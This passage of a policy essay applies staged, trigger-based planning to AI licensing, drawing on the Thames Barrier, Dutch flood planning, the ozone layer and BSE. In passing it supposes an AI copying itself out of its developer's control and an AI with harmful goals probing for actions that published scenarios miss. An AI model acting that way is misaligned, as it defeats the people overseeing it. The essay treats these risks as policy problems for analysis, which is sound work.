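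Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants to apply the reasoning behind RDM to crises. AI companies' safety policies set conditions for releasing their own models, but include little on how companies and governments should act together if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The register's staff could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut a system down. The proposal includes no simulation, and companies may not want to reveal their plans.

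A model of AI catastrophe would need the same four parts as any other RDM study. The uncertainties, levers and measures are fairly easy to list, but the relationships between them are hard to specify. Nobody has a tested account of how much a licensing rule would reduce the chance of losing control of AI, whereas water planners know roughly how rain becomes groundwater. Analysts could build many competing models, as Rennels and colleagues did, but they would have to invent most of the components of those models.

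Some inputs are easier to get. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that from 2025 to 2045, annual economic growth could be 3.8 percentage points higher with AI agents than with AI used only as a tool. It assumes that developers solve the safety problems, so it could help estimate what a Halt would cost if AI were safe. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking forecasters how their predictions would change under different policies, because an official can't learn from a 20% forecast alone whether any particular action would lower it. The answers would be rough, but they would give analysts a range of values to test for a rule's effect. In the 36-future example, the choice depends as much on that effect as on the danger itself.

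## Planning in stages with signposts and triggers

Officials can use a stress test to find the conditions under which a policy would fail, but not to learn whether those conditions will occur. Without settling that now, they can take a first step, decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, and prepare the next step. In the licensing example, they could start with the Staged rule and move to the Halt if warning signs appear.

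### From a first step to a pathway

In 2006 Dutch scientists published new national climate scenarios, and the government had to revise every plan that relied on the old ones. To avoid doing this each time the forecasts changed, planners began asking how much change a flood defence could withstand, and used the scenarios only to estimate when that much change might come. If a dike works up to one metre of sea-level rise, a new forecast changes the estimated date when the sea will reach that limit, but not the limit itself.

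*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) builds a planning method around this idea. Planners set a minimum standard, such as a flood-safety norm. For each possible action, they find the "adaptation tipping point", the conditions under which the action no longer meets the standard. They then estimate when the action will reach that point, which is its "sell-by date". A rough estimate is good enough, such as "about 50 years, at least 40 and at most 60".

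The planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with each switch to a new action coming before the current one stops working. In one illustration, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would help for only about five more years. Actions A and D would work for the whole century, and C would too in all but one scenario. A government could still start with C if it were cheaper, provided it could switch when that scenario began.

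To know when to switch, planners choose signposts (indicators to watch) and triggers (the values at which a prepared action starts). A trigger has to come well before the tipping point because the next action takes time to carry out. If the sea rises by 3.6 mm a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to build, work has to start by the time the sea is about 11 cm below the old barrier's limit.

The most obvious signpost is often a poor one. For example, planners care most about severe floods, but these are too rare to show a trend, so average sea level may give an earlier and more reliable warning. Haasnoot and colleagues also include triggers for actions that take advantage of opportunities, and for a full reassessment if the plan's main assumptions fail.

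### What the option to wait is worth

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Suppose the officials put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and know that a perfect warning will arrive in time. They can start with the Staged rule and halt only if AI is dangerous, for an average loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. Without a warning, their best choice is the Halt, with an average loss of 68. The option to decide later is therefore worth 40, though real warnings can be late or wrong.

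In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that option value is a reason to avoid irreversible steps. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there next year, but it can't restore a flooded valley after learning what the valley was worth.

With AI, waiting can have irreversible effects too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, nobody can recall all the copies. A government that waits for better evidence about such releases may lose the chance to prevent them. A Halt can also have permanent effects, because research teams may break up and patients may die waiting for a medicine. The advice to keep options open therefore doesn't favour any of the three policies by itself. Officials have to ask which options each policy would close off, and how soon.

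In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) discusses the same problem using the International AI Safety Report's term, the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. Xavier suggests classifying each use of AI partly by how easily people could reverse a mistake.

### London's flood defences and the Dutch delta

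The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, is one of the best-known staged plans. It covers the defences that protect 1.42 million people in and around London from tidal floods. These include the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that operators close before a dangerously high tide. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) sets a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher river walls upstream would reduce closures, because operators could safely let more tides through.

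The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences. It checks them every five years and revises the plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency keeps the planned wall heights but brings the deadlines forward.

The first full revision did this, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains:

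| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for deciding how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Date the upgraded or new barrier must be working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also reopened its decision about the barrier. The 2012 plan favoured two options, but a new economic review found that all the options were now much closer in costs and benefits. The agency will compare them again by 2030.

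The number of closures did not prompt the earlier deadlines. By 2021 it showed no statistically significant increase. There were 50 closures in the year from mid-2013, but only two other years had more than ten. A trigger that reacted to a single year would have given a false alarm, and one that required a clear trend would not have fired. Sea level was a clearer signal, rising by an average of 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018 but 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh credit the new upstream deadline to a model that simulates future closures from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and forecast accuracy.

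Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials now think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take 30 years to build. If it does, a decision in 2040 would deliver a barrier in 2070, just in time for the published plan. To have one by 2050–2060, the government would have to decide between 2020 and 2030.

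The replacement could cost at least £20 billion, more than the £16.2 billion that the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that some people inside the agency doubt whether the upstream walls are feasible, because so many landowners would have to cooperate. These are officials' views reported in the press, and the published date is still 2070. If the officials are right, the agency noticed the problem but underestimated how long the next step would take.

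The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, helped develop and adopted the pathways method. Its thresholds are physical conditions, such as the sea level at which a dike or barrier no longer meets its standard. It reviews its main strategies every six years, and the first review, in 2020, kept most of them. The largest response to new evidence so far has been a research programme that the government began in 2019, after studies suggested that Antarctic ice could melt faster than expected, to find out how much sea-level rise the current strategy could handle.

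### If-then commitments on AI

AI companies use a simpler kind of trigger. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises a specific response if a model gains a certain ability, such as tightening security if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels all work roughly like this. According to Mengesha, the companies have firmly promised to withhold models that lack the required safeguards, and have named who decides.

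Some of these triggers have fired. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out that their model had the dangerous ability, though neither had shown that it did. A trigger like this misses fewer dangerous models than one that requires proof, but it gives more false alarms. Those are easier to accept when the response is extra security than when it is a Halt.

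Companies have also made their commitments easier to relax. Mengesha points out that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. This stops a careful company from losing ground to a careless one, but it lets one careless company weaken the protection that others provide. Mengesha also finds no clear trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself.

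Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for governments. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The other is AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

As of December 2026, neither trigger has clearly been met, partly because both are vague. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but it is unclear how reliably they must succeed to meet the first trigger, or whether the weeks are a person's working time or the machine's. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so one could argue that the second trigger has been met by counting code, or that it hasn't by counting decisions about what to research.

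Experts also disagree about what should happen when a trigger fires. Xavier wants some controls, such as independent review or suspension, to start automatically. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" and want triggers to prompt a reassessment instead. They note that AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years without any dramatic change in policy. That may show that people choose poor thresholds, which supports Sarma and colleagues, or that governments rarely act unless they have committed to it in advance, which supports Xavier.

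### How good the signpost has to be

In the licensing example, the officials start with the Staged rule and move to the Halt when the signpost fires. Let *d* be the chance that, if AI is dangerous, the signpost fires and the government acts in time. The expected loss if AI is catastrophic is then 100*d* + 400(1 − *d*), or 400 − 300*d*.

Suppose the signpost also has a 10% chance of firing when AI is safe. The loss in that case is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15, compared with 10 for the plain Staged rule. The plan is worthwhile only if its average loss is lower than that of the best fixed policy:

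| Probability of catastrophe without a rule | Best fixed policy | Its average loss | Plan's average loss | Plan is better if *d* exceeds |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | Staged rule | 21.7 | 26.55 − 9*d* | 0.54 |
| 10% | Staged rule | 49 | 53.5 − 30*d* | 0.15 |
| 20% | Halt | 68 | 92 − 60*d* | 0.40 |
| 50% | Halt | 80 | 207.5 − 150*d* | 0.85 |

Even a mediocre signpost helps when the probability is near 14.3%, where the Staged rule and the Halt are equally good. At 3%, false alarms are the main problem, and halving the false-alarm rate to 5% halves the detection rate the plan needs, to 0.27. At 20%, missed warnings matter more, and the same reduction in false alarms lowers the required detection rate only from 0.40 to 0.37.

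A good test alone does not make *d* high. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, the government has an 80% chance of acting on the result, and there is a 60% chance that it acts in time, then *d* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.38. At a 20% probability of catastrophe, the officials would do slightly better to start with the Halt.

The 10% false-alarm rate also has to apply to the whole life of the plan. If the government runs five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. At that rate, and with a 3% probability of catastrophe, even perfect detection wouldn't justify the plan.

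Officials can reduce this problem by having an alarm start only a short pause, which they lift if the alarm turns out to be false. If that pause adds 10 to the loss, compared with 50 for a full Halt, the detection rate needed at 3% falls from 0.54 to 0.11. This is a good argument for an automatic pause followed by a deliberate decision, as long as reviewers can tell a false alarm from a real one.

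### How good AI signposts are

Nobody has measured *d* for AI catastrophe, and there is little reason to assume it is high. Many AI triggers depend on tests of what a model can do. Mengesha cites research showing that even sophisticated tests fail to capture how risks develop in the real world, especially when attackers adapt or conditions change quickly. A model could stay below the trigger in a test and still be dangerous in use.

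A government would also depend on the companies for some of the best evidence, because they are best placed to track how much of their own research AI does. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may not want to share these figures because of competition and the possible response from regulators. A company that expected its figures to trigger a Halt would have even more reason to keep them private.

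Public tests have their own weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% on the general-knowledge test MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test does little to show which is more capable. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on the test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. Companies can also prepare for a test, whereas nobody can adjust the sea level that a tide gauge measures. For one public ranking, Meta entered a specially tuned model that differed substantially from the version it released.

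Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals. But these trends measure what companies put into AI, and more computing power doesn't guarantee a more capable model. The researchers recommend watching several imperfect signals together, including private tests and how long a task AI can complete on its own.

Officials would still have to decide how many signals must agree before the Halt starts. Suppose two independent tests each have a 70% chance of spotting dangerous AI and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the government always acts in time. If either test can start the Halt, the detection rate is 91% and the false-alarm rate is 19%. If both tests must agree, the rates are 49% and 1%. At a 20% probability of catastrophe, letting either test start the Halt gives the lower average loss, about 41 compared with 59. At 3%, requiring both gives the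 lower loss, about 18 compared with 23, and letting either test start the Halt does worse than the plain Staged rule. Officials who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree about how sensitive the alarm should be.

False alarms may do more harm than this calculation accounts for. Mengesha warns that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, which could make a government slower to act when the danger is real.

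### A plan that can keep up

Planners have far more time to respond to sea-level rise than to AI. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a projected rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. At the recent rate of 3.6 mm a year, the Thames rises less than 2 cm between the agency's five-yearly checks.

AI abilities can multiply in the same period, which makes triggers much harder to set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete projects that take a person 32 weeks, and that a Halt takes a year to arrange. If the length of project that AI can manage doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be 32/2³, or four weeks. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months, the trigger has to be 32/2⁶, or half a week. Officials who kept the four-week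 trigger would get only six months' warning.

Reviews have to be more frequent too. In 2021 the Thames plan had 49 years left before its 2070 deadline, so the five years between its reviews were about a tenth of the remaining time. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If human-level AI is about a year away, a tenth of the remaining time is around five weeks. Xavier's quarterly or half-yearly reviews would then be too slow, as would the annual assessments that Sarma and colleagues reject.

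A government can shorten the lead time for a Halt much more easily than for a flood barrier. It can pass the law, train inspectors and agree on the legal test for a pause before any signpost reaches its trigger, so that starting the pause takes only days. Preparation at home won't shorten negotiations with other countries, though, and a Halt in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere continue.

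If the officials still doubt that they would be warned in time, they can start with the Halt and move to the Staged rule once they have good evidence of safety. Suppose they have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing dangerous AI and a chance *s* of correctly clearing safe AI early enough to avoid most of the loss from the Halt. The losses are 130 if AI is catastrophic and 60 − 50*s* if it is not. At a 20% probability of catastrophe, this plan beats a permanent Halt if *s* exceeds 0.15. At 3%, it beats the plain Staged rule only if *s* exceeds about 0.83.

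If the monitoring produces no clear answer, or the government can't agree on what the results mean, development continues under the Staged rule in the first plan but remains halted in the second.

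## Preparing for harms nobody has listed

Officials can only choose signposts for dangers they have thought of. If AI causes a kind of harm that nobody has listed, the staged plans in the licensing example may give no warning of it. Adding more probabilities won't help, because the probabilities of the listed outcomes have to add up to 100%, which in effect gives any missing outcome a probability of zero.

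The officials could add a column headed "something else". Suppose they give it a probability of 5% and assign 5% of the remaining probability to catastrophe. They still have to enter a loss for each policy in a case they can't describe. The Staged rule keeps the lowest average loss unless its loss in that unknown case exceeds No rule's by about 390 or the Halt's by about 620. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can say whether the gaps would be that large.

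Running more simulations has the same limit. The 36 futures in the stress test combined three uncertainties, and testing more combinations of those three would still leave out any uncertainty that nobody had listed.

### The ozone layer

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects the histories of 14 hazards that governments were slow to control. Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer.

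In 1930, Du Pont began industrial production of CFCs, refrigerants that seemed harmless. In 1974, after 44 years of production, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would release their chlorine and start a chain reaction that destroys ozone. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, note that in 1975 the scientist Ramanathan warned that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases.

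Ozone loss was a listed harm after the 1974 warning, but in the early 1980s computer models predicted only small long-term losses, and measurements showed no significant trend. In 1985 Farman's team reported a loss over Antarctica much more severe than any prediction. The models had left out reactions on the icy clouds that form there in winter, so scientists could have varied the known inputs for years without simulating an ozone hole.

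Some governments acted before the evidence was strong. In 1977 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, under a law that required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm. Du Pont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but until 1986 it denied that such evidence existed. Governments agreed on international controls in 1987, two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole.

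### BSE

British officials acknowledged the first cases of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The disease spread through feed made partly from the remains of other animals. Cleeland (2018) reports in *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* that 170,000 cattle were infected, 4.4 million more were killed as a precaution, and 164 people in Britain died from the human form of the disease.

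According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, senior officials at the agriculture ministry saw a possible risk to people from BSE as soon as vets diagnosed the first cases. The dissenters whom Stirling credits with the first warnings were therefore not the only people to recognise a risk early. The officials kept the information within the ministry, and the government's Chief Medical Officer didn't hear of the disease for 17 months. The ministry also left out experts who might disagree with it, and it excluded the country's main disease surveillance service because involving it would have suggested that people were at risk.

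The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* uses the term "institutional ignorance" for cases where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers don't. Better communication can fix this. "Societal ignorance", where nobody knows, calls for research and for choices that leave room to adapt. BSE involved both kinds. The societal ignorance was that nobody in 1986 could say which tissues were infectious or whether people could catch the disease.

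Once ministers had said that beef was safe, it was harder to add precautions, because even a cheap new rule would have raised doubts about the old ones. Environmental health officers suggested removing the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, so that brain tissue couldn't contaminate the meat. Civil servants persuaded ministers not to require this, partly because it would have led to demands for similar action on spinal cords.

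Delay in acting on BSE was expensive. In 1987 and early 1988, about 1,200 cattle were recorded as visibly sick with the disease, and farmers sold most of them for human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensating farmers for destroying these animals would have cost about £1.5 million. Agriculture departments later expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001. The comparison relies on hindsight, and removing those animals wouldn't have ended the epidemic. A public inquiry judged the ministry less harshly than Van Zwanenberg and Millstone did, and concluded that it had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

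Officials can't use these histories to estimate how often dissenters are right. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in every case in the 2001 collection, people failed to act on a warning, so the collection contains no false alarms. The agency also points out that many of the chapters' authors took part in the events they describe.

A safer lesson is to test warnings early. For years the British government cited a lack of evidence that BSE could harm people, while delaying or never starting some of the research that could have found that evidence. A key experiment didn't begin until 1996. It tested whether cattle could catch BSE from feed infected with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep.

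### Inventing disasters on purpose

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a systematic search for harms that nobody has listed. They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst one possible. They divide catastrophes into three classes:

- **Observed** events have already happened.
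- **Imagined** events haven't happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail to assess.
- Events that **"God alone knows"** have neither happened nor occurred to anyone.

Every new scenario moves an event from the last class into the imagined one. The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from detailed fictional attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, for which it specified the street corner, the amount of caesium and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues would do something similar for AI, in repeated rounds:

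1. Scenario writers describe a catastrophe step by step, including points where somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. An agency combines these estimates with those for events that have already happened, and publishes the story and the result.
4. The writers start on a new story.

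Underwriters estimate the probability of each story, which ordinary scenario building often leaves readers to guess. They work apart from the writers so that they can judge each story sceptically. A calm underwriter can give a terrifying story a probability close to zero. But if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, one inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a government would ban the technology. Carpenter and colleagues think this is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

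Their mathematical model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If *N*(*t*) catastrophes happen by time *t* and the *i*th causes a loss of *Zᵢ*, the total loss is:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*)

The expected loss per year is *λ* × *ξ*, where *λ* is the average number of events per year and *ξ* is the average loss per event. The agency adds up these products for all observed and imagined risks. It leaves out slow, continuous harm, such as a gradual loss of human influence, and everything in the "God alone knows" class.

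Suppose a scenario has a 1 in 200 chance (*λ*) of happening each year and would cost $10 billion (*ξ*), so the expected loss *λξ* is $50 million a year. An analyst who relies on past events has probability *π* of noticing this danger, and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − *π*)*λξ* on average. If *π* is 20%, the average shortfall is $40 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues' model favours speculation partly because it assumes that random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. In the example, underwriters who overstated the frequency fivefold would arrive at $250 million, $200 million too high and much further from the truth than the estimate of the analyst who mostly ignored the danger. Underwriters can't learn from such mistakes in the usual way, because the events haven't happened. The terrorism exercise is little help here because it mainly requires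 insurers to report losses, not probabilities.

Detail also causes a problem that the model doesn't solve. Underwriters need an exact location to estimate the damage from a car bomb, but the chance of a bomb at that location on a particular day is almost zero. To get a useful frequency, they have to estimate how often a whole family of similar attacks would occur, and they would count some attacks twice if two families overlapped.

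Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writers may keep inventing disasters that resemble familiar ones. Real disasters can also cluster or set each other off, while the basic model treats them as independent. Criminals could learn from published stories, and an AI system with harmful goals could look for actions the stories don't cover, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. Even perfect estimates would not measure how much remains in the last class, and a long list could make officials too confident that little remains there.

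The process may be most useful for finding ways to prevent harm. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A government doesn't need to know how likely this attack is to see that it could monitor laboratory access and suspicious requests to AI models. The licensing officials should also commission stories in which the Halt leads to disaster, or the search will make only No rule look dangerous.

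### Estimating how often new kinds appear

Officials can estimate how often surprises happen without imagining any of them. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

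Suppose a government has recorded 40 AI incidents, and eight of them are unlike any other in the record. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 8/40, or 20%. We can justify this estimate by treating each recorded incident in turn as if it were the next one and comparing it with the other 39. Eight of the 40 would be of a new kind.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the process producing them stays the same. Neither assumption is safe for AI, because one new model can cause a burst of related incidents, and models gain abilities that earlier ones lacked, which would probably make 20% too low. The estimate will also be too low if companies hide their strangest incidents, because it assumes the record is a fair sample. Even if all the assumptions held, 40 incidents are so few that the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%.

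The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the incidents. It is 40/40, or 100%, if each of the 40 incidents counts as its own kind, and zero if they all count as "AI misuse". Officials should therefore settle the categories before counting, and base them on a practical test, such as whether two incidents need the same response.

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't measure severity. A new type of refund fraud and a new way for AI to escape human control would each count as one incident. The record also can't include an extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The 20% is therefore not the chance of an unlisted catastrophe, and officials shouldn't enter it in the "something else" column. It works better as a rough check on whether their list of incidents is nearly complete. If it stays at 20% as the record grows, they should keep some money and staff free for problems they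 haven't planned for.

### Measures that work without a list

Surveillance can pick up a harm before anyone understands it. Researchers found the ozone hole by luck, during work that had another purpose. For AI, a government could monitor specific dangerous abilities and also general signs of trouble, such as unexplained network traffic or sudden changes in hospital admissions. Broad monitoring gives more false alarms, and people need time to investigate them.

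Reversible commitments limit the damage from any kind of mistake. The European Environment Agency suggests looking for warning signs that can be spotted without knowing what the harm will be. CFCs were new to nature, lasted for decades and spread around the world, so people could have worked out in 1930 that any problem CFCs caused would last a long time. Published AI models, which nobody can withdraw, share some of these features.

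**Redundancy** means having a backup, such as a hospital's ability to work on paper if its software fails. It helps less when one event can disable both the main system and the backup. The Fukushima nuclear plant had backup generators, but the tsunami flooded most of them.

**Diversity** deals with that problem by using systems likely to fail in different ways. Suppose a country runs its public services on one AI model, which has a 2% chance each year of being shut down by a hidden flaw. If four suppliers each run a quarter of the services, and each has an independent 2% chance of failure, the chance that all four fail in the same year is about one in six million. But if the suppliers train their models on much the same data, and a shared flaw has a 0.2% chance each year of shutting them all down, the yearly chance of total failure is at least one in 500 however many suppliers there are.

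Diversity also raises the chance that at least one supplier fails in a given year, from 2% with one supplier to 7.8% with four independent ones. That is a good trade if each failure closes only a quarter of the services for a day, but a terrible one if a single failure could cause a global catastrophe, because each extra developer adds another chance of one. Officials should therefore want variety in the systems people rely on, but not necessarily more companies building the most dangerous models.

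### Planning for capabilities

A government can also build a general capacity to respond. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that governments should ask what they need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of preparing for the most likely one.

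Their method starts with 28 varied scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-aided biological and cyber attacks. For each type, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for scenarios that fit the different combinations. They then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use.

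Raters judge every capability against every scenario. They first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. The scenarios have no probabilities, and officials can apply different decision rules to the same ratings.

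In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and working with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing models already in use qualified in 32%.

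The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may achieve little. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be 28%. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two steps that need few resources: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking whether the government has working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

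The ratings are far too limited to base a budget on, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The method also depends on its own list of scenarios. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting capabilities. A capability that helps in many varied scenarios is probably more likely to help in an unlisted one, but the pilot didn't test this. Researchers could test it by choosing capabilities based on three of the four crisis types and checking how well they work in the fourth.

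### The precautionary principle

Even with these measures, officials still have to decide how much to restrict a technology that may have harms nobody has listed. The precautionary principle is the best-known answer, but the name covers rules of very different strength.

| Form | What it requires | Result in the licensing example |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak**, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration | Governments must not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage | Removes one excuse for No rule, but doesn't choose between the Staged rule and the Halt |
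| **Strong**, close to the 1998 Wingspread Statement | People who want to go ahead must first show that the activity is safe | The Halt, until developers can show that more capable models are safe |
| **Catastrophic**, developed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein | Governments should take special care to prevent catastrophic worst cases, even without reliable probabilities, while considering the cost | The Staged rule or the Halt, depending on what each would cost |

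The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say when strong precaution is reasonable. Gardiner connected it to maximin, the worst-case rule applied without probabilities, and took three conditions for using it from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care little about any gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
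- The other options have possible outcomes that they couldn't accept.

Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that people can't justify a ban by inventing a fantastic disaster.

In the original table, the Halt comes close to meeting these conditions. Many people distrust the probabilities, and losses of 400 or 1,000 may be unacceptable. The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. The Halt guarantees a loss of at most 100, and choosing No rule instead would save only 60 if AI is safe. But officials who worry about delayed medicines already dispute that figure.

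Unlisted harms weaken the case further, because the guarantee covers only the outcomes in the table. If the Halt could cause an unforeseen loss of more than 400, its worst case would be worse than the Staged rule's listed one. The Staged rule and No rule could also cause larger losses than the table lists. Maximin therefore can't rank the three policies under real ignorance, where nobody knows their worst cases.

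In a 2020 article, Sunstein called maximin a bad general rule for regulation because it can make people give up a great deal to avoid a very unlikely harm. Sunstein thought it could still make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is extremely bad, but found the choice much harder if avoiding that case means very high costs or the loss of very large gains. Some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", and a ban could prevent that as well as a disaster. People who disagree about a Halt often disagree about how to weigh these two possibilities.

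### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Having no rule could allow a catastrophe. A Halt could leave people to die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, or push development into secret projects. The Staged rule carries some of both dangers. If officials may choose only a policy shown to be safe, they can't choose any of the three. In practice people avoid this result by noticing some dangers and overlooking others, so the principle seems to give clear advice, but that advice depends on which dangers they notice.

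Defenders can correctly reply that the charge doesn't apply to the weak form, which forbids nothing. But the weak form also gives officials little help with a hard choice.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better reply, which is to apply the same test to the precaution as to the original danger. Officials decide how much evidence of how serious a harm is enough to justify acting. They then reject any precaution that would itself cause a harm meeting that standard, and prefer whichever remaining one has the smallest drawbacks. Suppose the standard is a credible account of how a policy could lead to mass death. The policy of having no rule fails if the officials accept the arguments about loss of control. The Halt fails only if somebody can give an equally credible account of how it could lead to mass death, perhaps by delaying medicines. If all three policies fail, the officials have to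 set a stricter standard or redesign a policy.

Steel's test forces people to be consistent, but they still have to choose the standard. *Twelve late lessons* lists several levels of proof, from a scientifically based suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and recommends that governments say openly which one they are using. Choosing a level, like setting a trigger, means trading off false alarms against missed warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* describes regulation as a balance between restricting innovation too much and permitting too much harm.

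The officials cannot apply a standard of proof to harms that nobody has described, so for those harms they can only compare features of the policies. Under No rule, companies could spread new systems around the world faster than anyone could study them, and some releases would be permanent. Unlisted harms would therefore have more chance to grow than under a national Halt, which a later parliament could repeal. But a worldwide Halt would probably need new powers to monitor computing centres everywhere, and those powers could also be hard to undo and have effects that nobody has listed.

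## Deliberating when people disagree about what counts as harm

Two officials could agree on exactly how inspectors would enforce a worldwide Halt and still disagree about whether the inspections would be a harm. One might see them as a sensible safety measure and the other as a dangerous concentration of power. A better forecast wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because neither official is wrong about a probability. This is ambiguity in Stirling's matrix, and the methods for it involve asking people what they value and why.

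New data can even start a dispute of this kind. In 2003 British scientists published the first results of large field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops that tolerate weedkiller. Growing GM oilseed rape and beet harmed wildlife more than growing conventional varieties, while GM maize was better for it. In *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* (2004), Stirling and Mayer, then director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, report that some scientists said the trials should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred ones that also tolerate weedkiller. More fieldwork could not have shown which comparison was right.

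### Agreed scores, different choices

Suppose the officials in the licensing example agree on how each policy scores on three criteria. One of them, "spread of power", means how widely people share control over AI. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores better.

| Policy | Safety | Spread of power | Benefits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Staged rule | 60 | 50 | 70 |
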